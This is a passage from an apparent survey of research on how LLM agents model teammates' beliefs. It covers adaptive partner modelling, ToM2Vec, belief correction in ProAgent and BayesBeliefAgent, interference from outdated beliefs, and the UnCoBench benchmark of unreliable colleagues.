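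The adaptive agent models its partner at depths 0, 1 and 2, instead of fixing one depth in advance, and tracks which version predicts the real partner best. With the Hedge algorithm, each version starts with a weight of 1, and a wrong prediction multiplies its weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If Bob stays put in one encounter, depths 0 and 2 are both wrong, and depth 1 then has 58% of the total weight. After three such encounters it has 91%. The agent picks one version at random in proportion to the weights and responds to its prediction. A second variant of the agent, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the depth that has made the fewest mistakes.

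Mu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, running each pairing 30 times. In one test, a variant of the hallway problem, two agents chose between two options for 15 rounds and scored 5 points whenever their choices differed. When the agents could see only the previous round, every matched pair scored the full 75 points and every mismatched pair scored 0. In a deliberately symmetrical version of Overcooked, matched pairs finished in 44 to 51 steps, while mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, the limit. The adaptive agents scored 70 or more in the two-option game with partners at every fixed depth.

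Two adaptive agents paired with each other scored 0 when they used Follow-the-Leader, apparently because they kept changing their estimates at the same time. Hedge's random choices usually broke this deadlock, and pairs using Hedge scored 64 to 68.

The effect is much weaker when there is more than one way to coordinate. With three options instead of two, and a setting that made the model's choices more random, mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 46 to 74. The agents in these tests also couldn't talk. In the hallway, Alice could just write "I'll move". The method estimates how a partner reasons about a situation both agents can see, so it wouldn't help an agent work out whether Bob had looked behind the cereal box.

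### Keeping several guesses open

If Alice writes "Bob is going to fetch a plate" in her notes, she has committed to one guess. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary language pushes agents to commit to a single guess like this, and trains a model to represent its partner in numbers instead. An LLM computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes, and normally turns the latest one into the next word. ToM2Vec instead feeds the latest hidden state back in as input, ten times, before the model writes anything.

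Training takes four steps:

1. Two copies of the same model, Qwen3 8B, play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning.
2. Software takes ten hidden states from that reasoning: one at the start, one at the end and eight spread in between.
3. The main agent, which sees only its own information, produces ten hidden states of its own.
4. Training adjusts the main agent to bring its ten closer to the partner's ten.

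The measure of closeness is the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the agent's prediction and $z_k$ is the partner's actual hidden state. The loss is zero when every prediction points in the same direction as the corresponding hidden state. Training gives no reward for playing well. During a real game, the agent has no access to its partner's reasoning, so it produces its ten predictions and then reasons and acts with them in its context.

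With this loss function, one prediction can cover several possibilities. If partners in Bob's position go for onions 70% of the time and for a plate 30% of the time, the prediction with the lowest expected loss points along a weighted average of the two that leans towards onions. This average isn't quite the same as two separate hypotheses, though, and the experiments don't establish that the model can recover both possibilities from it.

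The next table compares ToM2Vec with the untrained model and with a version trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning in words.

| Test | Untrained | Trained to write its guess | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Six-party negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, intercepting the other team's code | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
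| Hanabi, a card game with hidden hands (out of 25) | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Catching an opponent together (6 games) | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Escaping an opponent together (12 games) | 75% | 67% | 92% |

The best evidence comes from Overcooked, where ToM2Vec outscored all six methods it was compared with, including Adaptive Theory of Mind (98.9 on average) and a plain instruction to think about the partner (96.4). An agent given its partner's real intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the gain possible with perfect information. When paired with GPT-5.4, which was not a partner in training, ToM2Vec scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model.

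The other results are weaker. The paper's main text calls the rise in negotiated deals significant, but the tests in its appendix show no significant difference from any baseline. The differences from the version that writes its guess in words could also be due to chance in Hanabi and Decrypto. Most of the evidence for using hidden states instead of sentences therefore comes from one cooking game.

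Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned anything about its partner's mind or was just playing better. They paused games of Overcooked and asked it to choose, from six options, what the partner thought the agent was trying to do. The trained model was right 52.3% of the time and the untrained one 41.7%. Another test used 50 scenes in which one player hid ingredients in cupboards and another moved them while the first was away. ToM2Vec correctly predicted where the first player would look 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the untrained model. A majority vote over three ordinary attempts did equally well.

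The ten lists of numbers also have a practical drawback, because nobody can link them to the message they came from and correct them later, as Alice can with a written entry such as "Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom."

### When thinking about a partner makes things worse

A partner's real plans are worth knowing, but a poor guess at them can be worse than none, as Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) found in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* They had a robot and a simulated human carry out 1,000 household tasks without talking to each other. Four language models took turns controlling both agents. In some conditions an agent could see what its partner was doing when they shared a room, and in some it had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

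With DeepSeek V3.2, seeing the partner reduced unnecessary rearranging of objects from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions and raised success from 82.3% to 83.6%. When the model had to predict the partner instead, success fell to 75.2%. Across the four models and four combinations of shared information, the instruction to predict lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons.

The likely reason is that agents treated their predictions as facts. An agent that expects its partner to clear the table will leave the table alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody clears it. The predictions were often wrong. Even when a model named the right type of action, such as picking something up, it got all the details right only about half the time. The 250-token limit on each reply may also have contributed, because an agent that used some tokens to predict its partner's actions had fewer left for its own plan.

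The same experiment also bears on keeping sources separate. In one condition, agents in the same room automatically pooled what they knew about objects, without a record of which agent had supplied what. Three of the models succeeded about as often as before, but Llama 3.1 8B's success rate dropped from 60.9% to 54.3%. It recovered to 62.3% when the model could also see what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model couldn't connect an object's sudden change of position to the partner who had moved it.

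*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) reports more mixed results. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and a district's health falls when it runs short of any of these. In one optional module, each agent writes down what it expects the others to do. In another, it writes down its own beliefs, and a logic solver checks them for contradictions. If the solver finds a contradiction, the agent gets an explanation and up to three attempts to fix it.

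GPT-4o did well with or without the modules, perhaps because it had little room to improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest scores overall but improved when it had both modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the module about teammates and got worse when it had the belief module as well. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo improved, the results don't support a simple rule that strong models benefit and weak ones get confused. Kostka and Chudziak ran no significance tests, and all five of their models are now old, so it is safest for designers to test such modules on the model they plan to use.

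The solver also can't detect a false belief unless it conflicts with another of the agent's beliefs. If Alice wrongly believes that the medical agent is on its way to district 3, and none of her other beliefs contradict this, the solver will miss the mistake she most needs it to catch.

### Reconstructing beliefs from what people say

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used recordings of human teams to study how much an agent can learn about its teammates' beliefs from their messages alone. In each team, a searcher walked through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere guided them by voice, using an incomplete map. Three LLMs read the transcripts of six such conversations and recorded, after each of 1,142 utterances, what both people believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Human annotators did the same from the transcripts. The reference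 record came from annotators who could also watch video from the searcher's head camera.

An LLM judge then compared each record with the reference. These are the totals for all six conversations.

| Record made by | Searcher and director hold opposite beliefs | Entry missing | Entry without support | Entry wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 |
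| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 |
| Humans without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 |

The human annotators had many discrepancies too, so a large part of the difficulty comes from not being able to see the building. The models differ mainly in how readily they add beliefs that nothing in the reference supports. For instance, a model might record that the searcher has a new goal when the searcher has only said "okay". The models' errors clustered around descriptions of places and around hesitant or broken speech.

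These counts can't support a ranking because each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the humans'. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' findings on one conversation by hand, 87.6% of o3-mini's were correct, compared with 72.5% of Claude's findings about its own record and only 52.4% of its findings about the humans'. The first column of the table is also hard to interpret, because a searcher and a director can really disagree about where the green box is, and a good record of their beliefs should show that.

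### Where models stood in 2026

Newer models do well on the simplest tests. In the classic test, someone puts an object in a container and leaves, the object is moved, and the question is where that person will look for it. In a version reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability close to 100% to the correct container, where the person still believed the object was. GPT-4o-mini assigned it 12 to 35% and seemed to be estimating where the object could be instead of where the person thought it was.

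Results are more uneven when models have to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to create beliefs in others. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points above the human participants, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18 points below them.

Following who knows what through a conversation remains harder. FANToM, a test from 2023, uses chats in which people come and go, so some of them miss things. Its questions about each gap cover what a person believes, who could answer a question, and who has heard a given fact. Lukas Frei ran a fifth of the test on newer models and counted a conversation as correct only if the model answered all of these questions correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3%. In Frei's run, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed 60%.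 Graduate students scored 87.5% in the original study, but Frei replaced that study's grading method, so the comparison with them is only rough.

The models did best when they chose between two beliefs, and worse when they had to list everyone who knew something. They sometimes overestimated what a person knew and sometimes underestimated it. Claude Opus 4.8 said a man knew a story that another guest had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left out someone who had plainly been present, because he hadn't said anything to confirm that he had taken it in. An agent that overestimates what a teammate knows won't tell them things they need to hear, and one that underestimates it will keep telling them things they already know.

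Some of the model's answers were reasonable but marked wrong. In one chat, Collin greets Nina, who has just arrived, as Elena. Elena is a guest who had already heard about his family's New Year tradition. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

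## Correcting the picture of a teammate after a wrong prediction

Alice can discover that her partner model is wrong when Bob does something she didn't expect. To do this, she needs a loop in which she predicts his next action, stores the prediction, observes what he does, compares the two, and corrects the partner model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call the last step "belief correction" in *ProAgent*.

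ProAgent is an LLM agent for the two-player version of Overcooked. Before each move, it analyses the kitchen, predicts what its teammate intends to do, and then picks a job, such as putting an onion in a pot. It stores all three in a fixed-length memory that drops the oldest entries first. When the teammate acts, ProAgent checks the action against the stored prediction.

Suppose ProAgent predicts "my teammate will fetch a dish", but the teammate picks up an onion. ProAgent can replace the prediction with "my teammate fetched an onion". This keeps its memory short and accurate, but it also removes the evidence that the prediction was wrong. If ProAgent makes the same mistake ten times in a row, its memory won't show the pattern.

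Alternatively, ProAgent can keep the guess and add a note that it was wrong. The model can then look for the cause and avoid the same mistake. However, the false statement stays in the prompt, and the model may follow it despite the note. The fixed-length memory also eventually drops annotated guesses, so the agent must record a lesson elsewhere to keep it.

The ProAgent experiments don't show whether it is better to replace a wrong guess about a teammate or annotate it, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two. They also didn't test an agent that left its wrong guesses uncorrected. They did test whether having a belief about the teammate helps. In one Overcooked layout, Cramped Room, ProAgent scored 204 points with both the analysis and the belief about its teammate, 184 without the belief, and 100 with neither.

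ProAgent's teammates, which are trained game-playing programs or imitations of human players, also never talk. ProAgent therefore has to correct its beliefs from their behaviour alone. Alice can also use what Bob has told her, and she can ask him.

### Why did the prediction fail?

Suppose Alice knows there is an apple in the kitchen, and Bob has agreed to fetch it. She expects him to walk to the kitchen, but he walks to the bedroom. Both of ProAgent's options would record that she was wrong about where he was going but not why, and her next move depends on the reason.

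| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that he would walk to the bedroom | Probability after | What he will do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is fetching the apple from the kitchen | 60% | 5% | 10% | Go to the kitchen after a detour |
| He believes the apple is in the bedroom | 20% | 90% | 58% | Search the bedroom |
| He has changed task | 20% | 50% | 32% | Leave the apple to Alice |

The last set of probabilities comes from Bayes' rule. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of what Bob did gives 0.03, 0.18 and 0.10. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.31, gives the new percentages.

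The new probabilities can change what Alice should do. Suppose a message takes up three of the pair's steps and a pointless search of the bedroom takes ten (invented numbers). Before Bob moved, there was a 20% chance that he had the wrong room in mind, so telling him where the apple was would have saved two steps on average, fewer than the message takes. Now it would save 5.8 on average. Asking whether he is still fetching the apple is worthwhile too, because if he has changed task, nobody is. Alice could say, "The apple is in the kitchen. Are you still getting it?" This also lets Bob reply that he has just seen another apple in the bedroom.

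Alice could also wait for more evidence. Bob would start making the bed 60% of the time if he had changed task and 5% of the time otherwise, so seeing him do it would raise the probability that he has changed task to 85%. Waiting requires no message, but if Bob is searching for the apple, he wastes steps in the meantime.

Her list of explanations may be incomplete. Suppose Bob leaves by the front door, which has a 1% chance under each of the three explanations. Bayes' rule then leaves her probabilities unchanged, but the total probability of his action is 0.01 instead of 0.31. When the total is that low, she should look for an explanation she hasn't listed. She may have made a mistake herself, like the assumption in CoBel-World that food would be in the kitchen.

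A partner's behaviour can also be a reaction to the agent's own. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks what a model believes about its opponent in games where both players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Some opponents always defected, while others played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The model was wrong about its opponent in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, and the more often both players had defected, the more it took the opponent for one that always defects. Both kinds of opponent defect after a defection, so the model can't tell them apart from those rounds. It could do so by cooperating once and watching the response.

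Even comparing a prediction with what the partner does takes care, because the partner is usually in the middle of an action when the agent makes the prediction. If Bob is already walking to the table, "he will walk to the table" only describes what he is doing now. In their household simulation, Szlatincsán and colleagues scored predictions once accepting either the partner's current action or its next one, and once accepting only the next. Under the stricter rule, accuracy on the type of action was 36.5% lower on average. Even when given the state of the whole house, the two Llama models got the type of the partner's next action wrong more than half the time. At that error rate, an agent that reconsidered its plans after every wrong prediction would do so more than half the time.

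### Replanning only after a real surprise

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities outside the LLM and use them to decide when the LLM should replan. Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, plays a version of Overcooked with burritos. Its hypotheses are about which job, or "skill", the partner is doing, such as preparing rice or washing plates. Ordinary code does the following:

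1. It starts from how often the partner has done each skill so far, adding one to every count so that no skill begins at zero.
2. It watches the partner's individual moves and updates the probability $b$ of each skill $\psi$:

$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l} \pi(a_l \mid \tau_l, \psi)$$

Here $b_{t'}$ is the starting probability, $a_l$ is a move by the partner and $\tau_l$ is what the agent has seen so far. The agent can't see how its partner chooses moves, so it uses its own movement program for $\pi$. This gives the probability that the agent would have made the same move if it were doing that skill.

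3. Before each update, it multiplies together the chances of the partner's recent moves under the skill it had thought most likely. A result below 0.04 counts as a contradiction.
4. It interrupts its own work only if the contradicted estimate had stayed the same for three updates and had a probability of at least 65%. The agent must also be partway through a skill and not have interrupted itself in the last six steps.
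5. It gives the LLM the updated probabilities, and the LLM picks a new skill.

The agent has to check whether a teammate's move contradicts its prediction before it updates its beliefs about the teammate's skill. After the update, the skill it considers most likely may be one that explains the move, so the check would miss the contradiction.

The 0.04 threshold works reasonably for sudden changes. If each unexpected move has a probability of 0.3, their product is 0.09 after two moves and 0.027 after three, so the third triggers the test. But ten moves with a probability of 0.7 each have a product of 0.028, so over the full ten-move window, a partner that behaves much as expected can also trigger it. Still, a fixed threshold can detect behaviour that fits none of the listed skills, such as Bob leaving by the front door, which a comparison between skills would miss.

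Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 partners trained to prefer different jobs. These are the average scores when both agents used GPT-4o.

| Layout | Partners' preferences concern | ProAgent | BayesBeliefAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plating and washing | 732 | 1,533 |
| Open | Chopping and cooking rice | 388 | 337 |
| Open | Fetching ingredients | 549 | 1,420 |
| Ring | Plating and washing | 313 | 663 |
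| Ring | Chopping and cooking rice | 161 | 231 |
| Ring | Fetching ingredients | 271 | 506 |

BayesBeliefAgent did better in five of the six settings, twice by a very wide margin. In a third layout, which forces the players to depend on each other, neither agent averaged more than 18 points. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still beat the LLM agents in most settings.

This comparison also doesn't test belief correction alone, because ProAgent could have lost to BayesBeliefAgent for either of two reasons. The version of ProAgent used here guesses its teammate's intentions but doesn't revise its beliefs during play, and it makes a new plan only when its current skill finishes, fails or times out.

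A second measurement, the "belief-action gap", better isolates the effect of interruptions. It is the share of decisions in which an agent is right about its partner's skill but still does something that doesn't complement it. BayesBeliefAgent had a gap of 20% in the Open layout and 28% in Ring, compared with 41% and 38% for the other agent. The two agents' accuracies in identifying the partner's skill were within one percentage point of each other. The paper's main text calls the other agent ProAgent, while its appendix labels the same figures as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. In either case, the agent that interrupted itself acted on its correct beliefs more often.

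Using the probabilities to time the interruptions seems to help more than putting them in the prompt. With the plating and washing partners in Open, the full agent scored 1,533. It scored 1,405 when it used the probabilities only for interruptions, 1,190 when it used them only in the prompt, and 1,080 without them. Scores varied a lot between runs, though. Across seven settings, adding interruptions to the prompt-only version reliably raised the score in two and reliably narrowed the gap in five.

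The clearest benefit of BayesBeliefAgent is that it replans rarely. In the same setting, it replanned twice per game. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a score of 1,490, and asking a separate LLM whether to replan led to 119 replans and a score of 1,480. Frequent replanning sometimes scored higher, for instance 515 against 337 with the chopping and rice partners in Open, so selective replanning reduces calls to the model but doesn't reliably earn more points.

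Alice would need to add to this method before she could use it on Bob. Its hypotheses are about what a partner is doing, and the agent's developers have to list them in advance. Alice could use it to notice that Bob had stopped heading for the kitchen, but the list doesn't include "Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom", the only hypothesis that gives her a reason to tell him something.

### When the old belief gets in the way

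*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes agents in simulated environments that kept a wrong belief after observing something that contradicted it. When the researchers corrected the belief by hand, the agents succeeded much more often. They could act on the right belief but hadn't adopted it from what they observed.

An agent can also record the new belief but later retrieve the old one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user's preferences changed several times, then asked for the current preference. When the conversation mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference in 75.5 to 94.5% of its answers. The rate was 25.5% when the repeated preference was labeled as out of date. If ProAgent annotates old entries instead of replacing them, a small model may therefore still use them,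 though much less often than without the annotation. GPT-4o never gave an old preference when the repeated mention was labeled this way.

Stronger models fail when the history is long and complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between numbered slots in a warehouse, and asked models about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the length limit cut off nine of Opus's responses. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state. Tracking these logs is harder than ignoring old entries, because each move depends on earlier ones, but building a partner model from a long record of what Bob saw and heard is hard in a similar way.

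The failure isn't simply forgetting. When Qwen gave an old preference, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The model had the right answer available and chose another. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which an LLM weighs the parts of its prompt. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

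$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how strongly the model favours the highest score. Suppose the current value's score is higher than each old value's by $2T$. Against one old value, the model picks the current one 88% of the time. Against seven, it does so only 51% of the time, although the current value's score hasn't changed. If Alice has revised her belief about Bob's whereabouts seven times and kept every version in her prompt, the outdated ones can outweigh the current one together.

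*Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a similar result from Wang and Sun, who had models read a stream of values that kept overwriting each other. The models' accuracy on the latest value fell towards zero as old values accumulated, even though the latest value appeared immediately before the question. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that, in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no uncertainty, so Alice couldn't rely on hesitation as a sign that she was using an outdated belief.

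Deleting the old belief keeps it from competing with the new one, provided that someone knows the old one is false. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied game-playing agents that keep notes in text files. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller when the researchers erased every mention of this belief. But another agent built worse towers after they erased a useful technique for shattering rocks from its notes.

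Deletion would also remove Alice's record of what Bob used to believe, and models are already poor at recovering earlier beliefs. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one, a customer assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that bookings require 24 hours' notice. Choosing from four options, the models correctly identified the person's current belief 63.9% of the time but the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

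In this test, the models had trouble recalling the old belief once there was a new one, the opposite of what the overwriting experiments found. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues planned specific changes of mind and flagged them with phrases like "Actually" or "I just realized", while the overwriting tests piled up many old values. The six models were also fairly old, and the smallest had 3 billion parameters.

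Alice still needs Bob's earlier belief to explain what he has already done, such as sending the message about the upstairs kitchen. She could store the full, dated history of his beliefs, put only his current belief in the prompt when she plans, and fetch the history when she has to explain a surprise.

Placing a reminder of the current value just before the question can also help, though the effect depends on the model. In Guo and colleagues' preference test, the reminder raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 5.4% to 98.4%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 41.7% to 65.4%. Redirecting the model's attention to the current value raised Llama's accuracy to 88.6%, but this requires access to the model's internals. Both remedies require software that has already identified the current value.

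### Repairing a teammate's false belief

Once Alice has concluded that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom, she may be right about what he believes even though the apple is somewhere else. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, tested how well models handle this situation with human users. The models had to infer each user's beliefs from a stated goal and up to ten actions. This inference works like Alice's, and it starts by treating common misconceptions as the most likely beliefs. The 390 cases, which an LLM helped to write, cover software, teaching, cultural differences and personal preferences.

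In one case, a cook tries to make Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. When the paste won't dissolve, he turns up the heat. InternLM addressed the problem as he saw it, suggesting egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix. GPT-5 corrected the belief that had caused the problem by telling him that the paste is a dipping sauce, not a soup base. Likewise, if Bob asks for help opening a bedroom drawer, Alice should first ask whether he is looking for the apple.

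Seeing more of the user's actions helped the models find solutions more than it helped them understand the user. On software problems, GPT-5's solution score rose from 39.9 when it saw no actions to 69.4 when it saw ten, while its score for explaining the user's belief rose only from 68.4 to 70.2. An agent can therefore fix a problem without working out the mistake behind it, and the person may make the same mistake again.

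When Ruan and colleagues told three models what the user really believed, the models' solutions improved. Swapping in a different user's beliefs and personal details made the solutions worse. Ruan and colleagues read this as evidence that understanding the user causes success, but irrelevant information in a prompt could worsen solutions for other reasons. The scores are approximate, since the LLM that graded the solutions gave the same mark as GPT-5.2 only half the time.

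Some false beliefs aren't worth correcting. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a household robot steps in only when a person's mistake blocks what they are doing. In the paper's example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

Most models hardly ever stepped in. GPT-5.4 did so in 10.6% of the episodes that called for it and correctly stayed out of 99.5% of the others. The second figure means little on its own, because a model called OneThinker scored 100% by never doing anything. Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, stepped in when needed 35.7% of the time and almost never did so unnecessarily. It completed the task in 14.4% of episodes, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.4.

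MindClaw keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person believes they are. Without these tables, it completed no tasks. This is more direct support for separating the two kinds of belief than CoBel-World provides, because people in MindClaw's tasks actually hold false beliefs. But some of the drop may have come from removing tables that the rest of the system was built to use.

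The robot's rule of waiting until the person is stuck suits people who dislike interruptions, but it can waste effort between two agents. Alice has good reason to write to Bob while he is still on his way to the bedroom, because otherwise he will search it for nothing before he gets stuck. If he might not want the apple until next week, she could note his mistaken belief without correcting it.

After sending the message, Alice can check a new prediction, that Bob will turn round if he read it and believed it. Until he turns round or replies, she should record that she told him where the apple is, not that he knows.

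## Noticing a faulty message and asking again

Suppose Alice asks Bob whether there is an apple in the downstairs kitchen, and he replies, "No apple upstairs." He may be right, and he may have an excellent track record, but his answer gives her no information about the downstairs kitchen. If she overlooks the word "upstairs" and applies Bayes' rule, she will get a precise but meaningless probability. She should ask him again, and doing this properly takes five steps.

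1. She notices that the reply doesn't fit her request or her other evidence.
2. She locates the fault. Here it is the room, but it could also be a date, a unit or a missing figure.
3. She chooses a follow-up. "What about the downstairs kitchen?" takes one message. If Bob hasn't been there, she should ask Charlie or look for herself.
4. She replaces the bad evidence, so that her plans rest on the new reply and no longer on the old one.
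5. She redoes any reasoning that used the old reply. If she had already put apples on the shopping list, she reconsiders.

A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer, so finding out which step failed requires looking closely at what the agent did. Bob's mistake may also affect how much Alice trusts him in future, and if she has passed his answer on, the team may need to correct its shared record too.

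### A true answer to the wrong question

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnCoBench (Unreliable Colleagues Benchmark) to test these steps. It has 1,000 groups of tasks. In each task, a main agent must decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions and, if one does, calculate a figure for that candidate. The facts are in the private records of five to seven colleagues, which are other agents with their own roles, so the main agent must query them. A program checks that the full evidence gives exactly one answer and that no necessary colleague's evidence can be left out.

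Each group has four versions with the same correct answer. In one version, every colleague is reliable. In the other three, one necessary colleague mishandles the first request, but the main agent can still get the right fact by following up.

In the paper's example, a committee is appointing a mine director. Among other requirements, candidates need at least 12 years of underground experience and must have passed a background check in March 2026. Only Marcus Vance qualifies, so the right answer is to appoint him with a relocation package of 60,000 Australian dollars (45,000 plus 15,000).

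| Version | What the colleague replies | What the main agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | Marcus did not pass the April 2026 check | Ask about March |
| Incomplete | Marcus has between 5 and 30 years of experience | Ask for the exact number |
| Missing | Nothing | Ask again |

The April reply is true, since Marcus passed in March and failed in April. But an agent that mistakes it for the March result will conclude that nobody qualifies.

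Huang and colleagues tested 13 models as the main agent. These are the percentages of tasks that seven of them got right.

| Main agent | All reliable | Wrong context | Incomplete | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |
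| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |

When their colleagues were reliable, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Claude Opus 5. With one wrong-context reply, Sol got fewer than half of the tasks right, while Opus still got nine in ten. Sol sent a corrective follow-up in 46.6% of these runs and Opus in 90.8%. Both figures are within a point of the model's accuracy, so the two models seem to differ mainly in how often they asked again. But follow-ups and correct answers match less closely than these rates suggest, because the records show Opus recovering the right fact and then answering correctly in only 78.5% of its runs.

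Opus made most of its extra queries when a reply was faulty, rather than double-checking everything. When all colleagues were reliable, both models averaged 2.18 rounds per task, where a round is one action by the main agent and can include several queries. With a wrong-context reply, Opus averaged 3.99 rounds and Sol 3.06.

Missing replies did little harm to 12 of the 13 models, which lost at most 3.3 percentage points, presumably because a missing reply is hard to mistake for an answer. Muse-Glimmer-30B lost 47.2 points. Recovery could be slow, however. Sol's average rose to 4.97 rounds, including about one and a half extra rounds of waiting, while Opus needed 3.24.

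Results for incomplete replies fell in between. Opus asked for the missing detail in 90.4% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often sent a general follow-up that didn't identify what was missing. If Alice needs six apples and Bob says there are "some apples", he may answer "Can you tell me more?" with their colour instead of the number.

Several faults at once are much harder to handle than one. In a mixed version, one colleague answers about the wrong context, another leaves out a value and a third misses the request. Six models scored between 5.8% and 45.2% on it, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at the top and Sol at 19.6%. If each fault had caused the same share of tasks to fail as it did alone, Gemini would have scored about 66% and Sol about 35%.

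The effect of having more colleagues with the same fault depended on the type of fault. As the number of colleagues giving wrong-context replies rose from one to three, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 11.6% to 0.2%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored about the same with three incomplete replies (89.6%) as with one (87.8%), but its score fell from 96.2% to 70.3% as the number of missing replies rose from one to three.

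UnCoBench is easier than real teamwork in some ways. In the mine example, the faulty reply names its month, so a careful reader can spot the fault. If a colleague wrote only "Marcus failed his background check", the message would contain no sign of a fault, and the main agent would have to ask which check as a matter of routine. The colleagues in the benchmark also have the right facts in their records, whereas a real teammate may not.

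### Did the agent miss the fault or fail to fix it?

To find out which step fails, Huang and colleagues stopped runs just after the faulty reply (or the missed request) and gave the main agent a hint. They used four levels of hint, each adding to the one before:

- One earlier exchange needs attention.
- It is the exchange with this particular colleague.
- This is what is wrong with it.
- This is what to do about it.

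None of the hints contained the correct answer. An agent that succeeds only with a hint can evidently carry out the remaining steps, while one that fails even with the last hint has trouble with the repair itself.

They tried this on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. With wrong-context replies, four of the six (Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma 4 31B) came close to their scores with reliable colleagues as the hints became more specific. These models could ask for the right fact and use it, but without the hints they hadn't recognised that they needed to ask or worked out what to ask for. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below their scores with reliable colleagues even when told exactly what to do, so they also struggled to carry out the request, take in the new evidence or revise their conclusions.

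All six models came close to their reliable scores on incomplete replies once they had the full instruction. When replies were missing, five hardly needed a hint, and Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered most of its loss once a hint identified the unanswered request. Sol and Opus were not among the six, so the evidence that Sol's problem is noticing faulty messages comes only from how seldom it followed up.

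The hints require somebody to know about the fault already. Huang and colleagues also tried a general warning, adding one sentence to the main agent's instructions: "Some role agents may be unreliable." It barely helped the four models they tested. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points with reliable teammates or a single fault. Gemma 4 31B went from 11.6% to 13.8% on wrong-context replies, compared with about 90% when its teammates were reliable. The largest change was in the mixed version, where Qwen3.8-27B rose from 13.5% to 18.9%.

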